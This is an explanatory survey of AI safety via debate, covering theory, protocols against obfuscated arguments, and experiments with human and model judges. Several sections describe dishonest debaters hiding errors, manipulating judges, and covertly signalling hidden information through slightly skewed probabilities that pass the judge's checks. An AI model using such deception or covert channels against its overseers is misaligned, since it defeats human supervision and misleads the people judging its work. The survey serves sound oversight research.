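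The problems such a program can solve by itself, such as adding up a list, form the class P. Given a written proof, it can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions may be very hard to find but are quick to check, like those of a giant sudoku. With a debate, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited. A written proof would need a reply to every possible sequence of moves by the opponent, which is far too much to read. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, and NP larger than P, but nobody has proved either.

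A debate in which Alice speaks first has the form

$$\exists x_0\;\forall x_1\;\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Here $q$ is the question, $x_0, x_1, x_2$ and so on are the statements, and $H$ is the judge, whose output is 1 if Alice wins. ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice can force a win if she has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge decides in her favour. Debates with no statements can solve problems in P, and debates with one can solve problems in NP. Each extra statement allows harder problems, and if the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, debate can solve problems in PSPACE. The proof is short because a standard textbook result shows that every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain like this.

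The theorem assumes optimal play, in which a debater always finds a winning statement if one exists. Finding one can require searching more continuations than any real computer could, so the theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It assumes a judge that never makes mistakes, and the proof uses a judge designed for each problem, such as a program that knows the rules of Go. Human judges make mistakes and can't be designed to fit the problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem does show that a judge's limited computing power need not, on its own, prevent it from supervising far stronger debaters.

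*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful arguers before a limited judge back to 1981 work on a theoretical kind of computer. It also notes that the 2018 rules work only for debaters with unlimited computing power. Later rules work for limited debaters, but only on narrower sets of problems.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any question an efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to inspect a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every step of a calculation made up of simple logic gates, and Bob points to one gate where he says she went wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and the three values at that gate, which comes to 23 bits for a calculation with about a million gates. These debaters are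 all-powerful too, and Alice still has to write out the million values.

### Debating with pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing non-black pixels, four or six in total, to a judge that saw only those pixels. The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels, and it decided which of the two claimed digits fitted better.

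| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, lie can change | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate columns show how often the honest debater won. The rise usually quoted, from 59.4% to 88.9% in the six-pixel game, came from two changes. Having debaters choose the pixels added 15 percentage points. The middle column shows the result of this change alone, with the judge still picking from all ten digits, as it did without debaters, and any wrong pick counting as a win for the liar. Making the liar name one false digit at the start and stick to it added the other 14.5 points. This handicapped the liar even though the experiment let it play a separate game for each of the nine false digits and win if any of them succeeded. Alice has the same constraint in the sum example, where she can't revise her total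 once Bob has attacked it.

The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could show only non-black pixels. The natural way to prove that a 5 is not an 8 is to show a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules didn't allow that. Rules that exclude one kind of evidence can make some lies much easier to defend than others.

The debaters in this experiment were not trained. Each chose its pixels with a search that tried 10,000 continuations per move and could consult the judge's network throughout. The results therefore describe nearly optimal play against a known judge, and don't show whether training would produce such play. The experiment also didn't test how the judge would have done with a single adviser, a setup called consultancy.

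The larger difficulty is that a debater could pick misleading pixels but couldn't invent one, whereas a sentence can be untrue, ambiguous or beside the point. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a general version of the pixel game in which debaters can only reveal true facts. If each debater has ten turns and the answer depends on at most ten facts, the honest debater wins by revealing them all. If it depends on eleven, the result can be as wrong as possible. For example, if the question is whether all eleven parts of a machine work, the honest debater can show that ten do but has no turn left for the eleventh, while the other debater talks about something else. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing a fact that looks damning until a second fact explains it, because the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the second fact.

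"AI safety via debate" suggests a simple check: swapping the speaking order to see whether the outcome changes much. If it does, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. The version with a changeable lie does badly on this test. With six pixels, the honest debater won 81.5% of games when speaking second and 67.4% when speaking first. With a fixed lie, the figures were 90.4% and 87.4%.

Language could also make debate work better than the pixel game, because it allows general claims. If Alice and Bob could only reveal single payments, one of them would have to go through all 1,024. They need only ten steps because Alice has to commit to subtotals that Bob can attack. OpenAI tried something similar with people, who argued over whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog and could each reveal one pixel. If the honest player claims that a spot is the cat's green eye and the liar calls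 it a blade of grass, the liar then has to explain why there is no green above or below it. Honest players tended to win, but these were informal games among staff, and the announcement gives no win rate.

### What a real debate needs

A debate in ordinary language can give reliable answers only if four conditions hold, and the 2018 paper raises doubts about each. The honest side must be able to find the flaw in a false argument, and the judge must be able to settle the final point in dispute. The judge's errors must not all be in the same direction, and training must produce skilled debaters.

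If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he can't refute. Self-play is supposed to prevent this, since both debaters are the same model, and the paper also suggests letting each debater see the other's internal activity. But equally able debaters can still have different information. In the discussion of OpenAI's paper, another reader pointed out that Alice could prepare by running a long calculation that Bob hasn't run, and then lie about the result. Researchers later described a worse case, the obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can find.

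The reader who had asked about the passport saw a different problem, with arguments that combine many uncertain points. The paper has debaters state their confidence in each point of such an argument, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. But even if Alice is well calibrated, some of her figures will be too high and others too low. Bob can focus entirely on the ones that are too high and make her honest case look careless. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this.

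The paper gives the example of a dispute over one line in a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters could narrow the dispute to whether one statement follows from three others, which a person can sometimes check from the logical form without knowing what the words mean. The paper acknowledges that this will leave readers uneasy, and human reasoning often relies on concepts that nobody can reduce to logical form. Short debates may also favour answers that are easy to defend briefly. For example, a debater might find it easier to defend a program's speed than its design, so training would reward fast programs with poor designs. Irving replied that this tendency could equally be called a preference for answers we can be confident of. The paper proposes that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance, provided it can show that the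 ignorance is justified.

Mistakes that vary from judge to judge are fairly easy to deal with. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Voting doesn't correct a mistake they all share, and a debater trained to win will learn to exploit it. The paper focuses mainly on belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already agree with its conclusion. It suggests training judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier that would make good judges better and biased judges worse, with some threshold of ability in between. It presents this threshold as an intuition, and nobody knew which side of it people were on. Debaters might also manipulate the judge outright. The 2018 paper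 suggests that short statements may leave too little room for this and that Bob may expose any attempt, but Christiano wrote in the discussion that he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack".

Self-play worked for Go, but no theory guarantees that it will find good play in debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe how training might cycle. Once both debaters become honest, neither gets practice at exposing lies, and both gradually lose the skill. Then one starts lying again and wins for a while. A debater who expects to lose also has little reason not to gamble on a misleading argument, because a bad defeat counts the same as a narrow one. A score that reflected the margin would discourage this, but the judge would have to make finer distinctions. Training for debate also takes more computation than training a model to answer directly, so a developer in a hurry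 might choose direct training even if it is less safe.

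## Arguments that hide their errors, and rules meant to stop them

In the payments example, if Bob knew only that Alice's total was wrong, he had to guess where the error was. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that people debating physics problems had the same difficulty, and that a dishonest debater could create it deliberately.

### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 100 steps, and the conclusion follows only if every step is right. One step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob may have solved the problem another way and be sure that Alice's answer is false, but he can only give each step a 1% chance of being the wrong one. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 95 steps, which is nearly the whole argument.

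The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest one can look the same. Even if all 100 steps are correct, Bob can lie and say that one is wrong but he can't tell which. Either way, the judge sees a long argument that one debater defends and the other disputes, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct. Barnes and Christiano call the dishonest version an obfuscated argument.

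Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. An honest debater can present such a test with a proof that the test works. A dishonest one can argue that RSA-2048 is prime by picking some number X and claiming that it has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of those claims is false, but if an honest debater could always say which, they could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano consider this example too easy, since the judge might realise that ruling out factors is much harder than checking the proof.

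Their physics examples lack that giveaway. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The claim must also sound like something an honest debater would say. After doing this many times, the dishonest debater has a stock of relevant false claims to build on, without needing to know which ones are false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments on such questions were also long and fragile. One had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final points.

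They had already found rules against several other tricks. To stop evasive answers, they made debaters state explicit claims and objections, one of which became the subject of the next round. To stop debaters from changing what their words meant, they added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved when it made the statement in question. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adapt its answer to it.

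They also changed the scoring of uncertain claims. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 compared with saying 98% when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09. But this scoring can't expose an obfuscated argument, because Alice doesn't need to exaggerate. She can agree that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and still say that the argument holds.

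Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough to search at random, or robust enough that its conclusion is false only when many steps are wrong. If a 100-step argument needs 20 wrong steps to reach a false conclusion, ten random checks will find at least one of them about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano doubt that many important decisions rest on such arguments, because experts often know things from experience that they couldn't justify to a layperson step by step. The evidence comes from one team's debates between people on one type of problem, so it shows that obfuscation is possible but not how often trained models would use it.

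### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to make Alice write down every step in a form that a person could judge, so that Bob can check each step and point to a wrong one. The protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) use this idea. If solving a problem takes $T$ units of computation, the honest debater needs at most on the order of $T \log T$ to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. A developer training a model to draft contracts could show human raters a fixed number of sentences from each contract, however long it was.

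The protocol also handles computations that involve chance. Under the 2018 rules, Alice could pick whichever random events suited her. Now she states the probability that the next step comes out as 1, and each side supplies a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. The outcome is 1 if the fractional part of the sum is below the stated probability. If Alice states 40% and the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, and since 0.3 is below 0.4, the outcome is 1. Bob can stop the debate whenever he thinks a stated probability is wrong, and the judge then estimates the correct one from repeated human judgments.

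The number of samples the judge takes can be enormous even if it doesn't grow. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reprints the rule with its constants. The judge takes $192d^2 \log 100$ samples, where $d$ is $150K$ and $K$ measures how strongly the final result can depend on the individual probabilities. For $K = 1$, that is about 20 million samples. A tighter proof might reduce this number a great deal, but the current rule describes how the number grows rather than how many samples a judge would need in practice.

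The larger problem is how much Alice has to write. For a change to a program, she would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* allows for long arguments, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the version an AI can judge is short. If the length of the person's version grew as the cube of the AI's, an argument that took 1,000 steps for an AI judge would take a billion for a human one. The debaters would then have to explore only part of the argument, as in the 2018 rules, and Alice could hide an error in the rest.

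A developer can test much of what this protocol requires. They can read Alice's argument to check that she has written out every step, and plant errors in finished arguments to measure how often Bob finds them. It is much harder to know whether a model that learned an answer from experience could write such an argument.

### Making Alice find Bob's mistakes

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to exploring only part of the argument, but they change what each debater has to do. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He states how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and Alice has to show where his figures are off. The debate goes like this:

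1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the question into a few smaller claims that settle it by an agreed rule, such as "all of these must be true".
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the smaller claims. He gives one for every combination of true and false, so he can express a belief such as "exactly one of these is wrong".
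4. A program draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule to it. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat moves 2 to 5 with it.
6. When the claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and Alice gains or loses by comparing that judgment with Bob's figure.

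Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Her reward in each round is

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\, (z_k - p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability Bob gave earlier, $z_k$ is 1 or 0 depending on the result, and $a_k$ is 1 if Alice called his probability too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. There are $k$ rounds left, and $\rho$ is above 1, so later rounds count for more. Suppose Bob gives 60% to "this program is correct" and Alice calls that too low. If his probabilities for the smaller claims then imply 90%, she gains an average of 0.3 times the round's weight. If he keeps giving false probabilities throughout, the person at the end can expose him. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a yes or no drawn from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

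Suppose Alice tries the argument with one wrong step in 100, splitting it into ten groups of ten. Bob says that her conclusion is false and that each group has a 10% chance of containing the flaw. When she picks a group, he gives each of its steps a 1% chance of being wrong. His figures are consistent, so she can't gain from a contradiction between them. If she says his 99% confidence in the last step is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. She would gain only if she could locate the flaw, but then Bob could have located it too if he is as capable as she is.

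This makes stated confidence part of the debate. Bob's figures in this example are perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, like those of Model A in the 100-question example. That is enough as long as Alice can't tell good steps from bad ones either. If she can pick out a group of claims on which Bob is overconfident, she can exploit that whether or not her own answer is right. The models that Yax and colleagues trained, which overestimated their accuracy most on questions they consistently got wrong, would therefore be poor estimators against an opponent who noticed the pattern.

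### Why one unknown weak step is too many

Bob could use the same figures against an honest argument. If all 100 steps are right, he can still claim that one of them is wrong and give each a 1% chance of being the one. Alice can pick any step and show that he was off by 0.01, but he was completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise Alice a win only if her argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

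$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

If an argument has 100 necessary steps and Bob gives each a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion is certain to be overturned under his figures, so $\rho$ is 100. When a single unknown weak step can overturn an argument, $\rho$ is as large as the number of steps the argument needs. A majority vote among studies can have a much smaller $\rho$, depending on how close the vote is.

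| Argument | Parts that must be wrong to overturn it | $\rho$ | Chance that one random check finds an error, if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps needed | 1 of 100 | 100 | at least 1% |
| 50 of 99 studies in favour | 1 of 50 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 66 of 99 studies in favour | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | at least 26% |

If Alice knows the answers to all her smaller claims and her argument is stable, she earns on average at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of times she splits a claim. If she answers dishonestly, some Bob who uses moderately more computation can hold her average to roughly that amount times her rate of right answers. An unstable argument therefore fails even when it is honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which builds a safety argument on this protocol, describes the result as no answer rather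 than a false one. Requiring stability could still rule out a lot of mathematics, since most proofs need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and debating only the rest.

Stability also determines how much work the protocol saves. Suppose Alice splits each claim into three true ones and needs only a majority of them. Two would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so $\rho$ is 1.5. After five splits, training would need on the order of $1.5^5 \approx 8$ debates to produce a useful signal, compared with $3^5 = 243$ if claims were picked at random. If Alice needs all three claims each time, $\rho$ is 3 and the protocol saves no work.

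Bob needs only "moderately more computation" if the number of claims per round is small, because the bound on his work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ claims. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the right answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't show that training will find him. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition above.

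Developers can check some of these conditions. Once the debaters have agreed on a rule for combining claims, anyone can calculate $\rho$. Developers can also track Alice's average reward, which should settle near a known level if training has worked, and measure Bob's calibration on questions with known answers. But nobody can see directly whether Alice knows the answers to her smaller claims, or whether Bob could have been better. Buhl and colleagues suggest training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed, and watching whether her reward falls.

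### A stronger guarantee for the same problems

The guarantee has two weaknesses besides requiring stability. It holds on average over many questions, so the protocol can fail on a particular one. The right strategy for Bob may also depend in a complicated way on Alice's. Li and colleagues remove both weaknesses with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or pick one part for the next round. A person judges the last claim.

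Bob can pick a part of the argument at random, however well Alice hides her errors, because the sensitivity rule ensures that there are enough of them to hit. In the case of 66 favourable studies, at least 17 must be wrong if the conclusion is false, so a random pick hits a wrong one at least about 26% of the time. For other rules, a standard optimisation method calculates how often he should pick each part.

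Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both debaters on every question, meaning it is the best strategy whatever the other debater does. Training should also be more stable if debaters can succeed without adapting to a particular opponent. However, the debate has to be repeated many times. With three rounds like the one about studies, Bob's chance of ending on a false claim is at least 0.26³, or about 1.7%, so he needs about 174 debates to catch Alice with 95% probability. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of the full argument.

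Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, with access to people's verdicts but no other information about how they judge. To handle more sensitive arguments, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge, for example that their verdicts on related claims follow a pattern.

Here too, anyone can check the sensitivity of Alice's argument, and Bob's strategy is explicit enough to program. The condition most likely to fail is the accuracy of the person who judges at the end. If one adverse verdict in 174 debates is enough to reject Alice's claim, a person who wrongly rejects 2% of true statements would reject an honest Alice 97% of the time. A developer can estimate that error rate on statements with known answers, but would then need more debates and a scoring rule that tolerates the errors.

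### How little a judge could read

Each repetition requires a human judgment, so it matters how little a judge could read in the best case. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the debate and the question together, to decide correctly. In the protocol described earlier, 23 bits were enough for a calculation with about a million gates.

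No judge can do much better. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, and each value can lead to a different place to look next, so ten reads can reach only about 1,000 places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach each of those bits, which takes about 20 reads. Allowing the judge to choose places at random and be wrong a third of the time saves at most three reads.

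These numbers don't conflict with the 174 debates above, because they apply to debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. With unlimited power, Bob can always find the wrong gate, so no argument can be obfuscated. It is not yet known whether a similarly small number would be enough for limited debaters. An experiment could easily record how much the judge reads in real debates and test whether that amount grows as slowly as the theory predicts.

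### Debaters who have to learn from verdicts

A debater in training also has to find out what the judge accepts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory mostly skips this by analysing a game in which the debaters already know the judge. The researchers also argue that an AI's advantage over people probably comes more from what it has learned about the world than from solving problems that need astronomical amounts of computation. In their model, questions arrive one at a time. The debaters propose an answer to each question, argue about it, and see the judge's verdict but not the true answer.

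In some constructed cases, opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Opposing debaters choose arguments to win, and the verdicts on those arguments may not be the ones that reveal most about the judge. These cases challenge the idea that competition is always best, but they don't provide a training method. The cooperating debaters share the goal of making few mistakes, and a developer who can't recognise mistakes can't reward debaters for avoiding them.

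Their result on wrong verdicts is more worrying. In ordinary learning of this kind, where the learner sees the labels, $k$ wrong labels cause roughly $k$ extra mistakes in the long run. In debate, on some problems, a learner that makes $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge makes on the order of $dk$ if the judge errs $k$ times. With $d = 10$, 100 wrong verdicts could lead to about 1,000 wrong answers. These problems are specially constructed worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real judging resembles them, though a developer can measure how often judges err on questions with known answers.

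### Correct verdicts and what else the judge comes to believe

Even if a debate always ends in the right verdict, a debater can choose among winning arguments and could use that choice for a purpose of its own. For example, a judge might correctly decide that a drug works after hearing only true statements, all taken from trials in which its side effects looked mild. Holland and colleagues study this freedom to choose.

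They show how it could work in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice has to state accurate probabilities. The judge has to tolerate some error because it can only estimate the true values from samples. With $K = 1$, it overlooks errors smaller than 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Suppose Alice changes a million 50% probabilities to 50.1% to signal one thing, or to 49.9% to signal another. About 501,000 of the outcomes will be 1 in the first case and 499,000 in the second. Chance alone rarely moves the total by more than 1,000, so someone who knew what to look for could usually read the signal, even though every probability she stated would pass the judge's check.

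Holland and colleagues prove that the information conveyed in this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while Alice still wins the debate. They measure how much the debate reveals about something the judge wasn't asked to decide. Revealing this is necessary for steering the judge's other beliefs but not sufficient, so they haven't proved that the judge will form a false belief. As a partial remedy, they have the judge look for small errors that persist in the same direction over many rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of signalling they studied.

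Developers can't detect such side effects by measuring how accurate verdicts are on questions with known answers. They could question judges on related matters before and after a debate to see whether their other beliefs had shifted, but they would only find shifts in the beliefs they thought to ask about.

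## Experiments with judges weaker than the debaters

The proofs for the protocols described so far assume that the debaters play well and that the judge gets the last small question right. Only experiments can show whether a real judge does better after hearing from more knowledgeable debaters. Researchers have made the judge weaker either by hiding a text that the debaters can read or by using a less capable model that sees everything the debaters see. The hidden-text experiments came first and produced the best-known successes, but they test debate on an easier task than the one OpenAI designed it for.

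### Judges who can't read the story

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test built mainly on science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Because the stories are invented, a judge can rarely work out an answer from general knowledge.

The first results were negative. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with up to three snippets from the story, and the writers earned a larger bonus for persuading a judge of a wrong answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, far too little to read the story. With the story alone, they got 62.5% to 70.2% of questions right, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. With the snippets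 as well, they got 72.3% to 74.0%, but with both snippets and arguments they got only 67.7% to 71.7%.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they could not rebut them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and gave a selected group of judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and snippets were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2% after them. None of these differences was statistically significant. When judges were encouraged to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, they gave wrong answers to 13% or 14% of questions, with or without the arguments.

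In both experiments, judges could look things up in the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), they could see only the short passages that debaters revealed, which the software marked as genuine. Most participants belonged to New York University's debate team, and each debater defended an assigned answer. After every round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, which carried a small points penalty. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

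The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and deceived the judge in 40% of those cases. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key passage out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage. Debates also ended sooner, after an average of 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference. As a consultant, GPT-4 left judges with the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong side and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. It was therefore much less likely to mislead judges than a skilled human deceiver, and an opponent had less to expose. GPT-4 also wasted much of its space in debates,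 where 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared.

Stronger models brought the advantage back. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo for the arguing. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debates ran for three rounds, again with verified quotations. These are the shares of questions that judges got right:

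| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The effect of persuasiveness matters more for the theory than these averages do. The model judge became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made consultants more persuasive. Extra skill helped both debaters, but it helped the one with the right answer more. This gives some support to the 2018 claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least when the lie can be refuted with a quotation.

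*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tests trained debaters rather than prompted ones. After a debate, the judge was right on 82.5% of the easier questions and 65.7% of the harder ones, nine percentage points more than after ordinary consultancy in both cases. Much of that gain came from hearing both sides. With two consultants, one for each answer, the judge was right on 82.2% of the easier questions and 62.0% of the harder ones. Letting the two sides answer each other added only 0.3 points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones.

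### Why a hidden text favours debate

In these experiments, the debaters can read the story and the judge cannot, but the debaters can quote passages to the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that Khan and colleagues' judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Parrish and colleagues had likewise found that people benefited from snippets but not from arguments. Much of debate's success on QuALITY may therefore come from two opposing debaters searching a long story for the relevant passages.

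Competition does help with that search. One of Parrish and colleagues' questions asks what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them to bounty hunters. An honest debater can point out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, but if the opponent fails to produce a mention, the judge has good reason to believe it. A lone consultant arguing for the wrong answer would not bring this up.

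This could be useful, since a debate can direct a judge to the relevant pages of an archive too large to read. Michael and colleagues' debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. But more quotations won't help a supervisor who already has the whole program or proof and can't follow it, and no software can mark a step of reasoning as genuine the way it can mark a quotation.

### A judge who sees the whole problem

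Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested both situations on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. When the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest was also more accurate after debate than when answering without help. But every judge was most accurate when it could read the article itself.

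The comparison was harder on questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge where nothing was hidden from the judge, because debate has to produce better answers than the judge gives alone.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

The one positive result, for GPT-3.5, is weak. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and testing four judges gave four chances of finding one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to gain because the debaters were copies of itself.

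The researchers also read 12 debates on logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The 2018 proposal expects a judge to recognise a mistake once somebody points it out, but in these debates the judge often failed to do so.

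In another comparison, the consultant could argue for whichever answer it believed. Judges then agreed with it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made them a little less likely to accept right answers and much less likely to accept wrong ones. That is worthwhile for a developer who wants to use the verdicts as rewards, because rewarding wrong answers teaches a model to produce more of them.

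### A critic for code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of judges who see everything. It changes the debate format so that no model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads it and says whether it agrees. The two then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

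The tasks were 976 programming problems, which hidden tests can grade, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The judge saw the problem and the full solution.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a careless judge. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 60% without having checked anything. To calculate F1 for the right solutions, count how many of them the judge accepted, double that number, and divide it by itself plus all the judge's mistakes:

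$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{mistakes}}$$

For the right solutions, the careless judge has 60 hits and 40 mistakes, so its F1 is 120/160 = 0.75. For the wrong solutions, a hit is a rejection, and the careless judge rejects none, so its F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, here 0.375. A judge that accepts 50 of the 60 right solutions and rejects 30 of the 40 wrong ones has F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.75, for a macro-F1 of 0.79.

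The table gives the results for the five pairs of models and each model's own success rate on the tasks. The gains are in hundredths of a point of macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14 |
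| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 0.615 | 0.773 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0 |

Of the five results, only the three large gains are statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues give the range of gains as 7 to 16 because the figure for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 when they simplified the judge's instructions.

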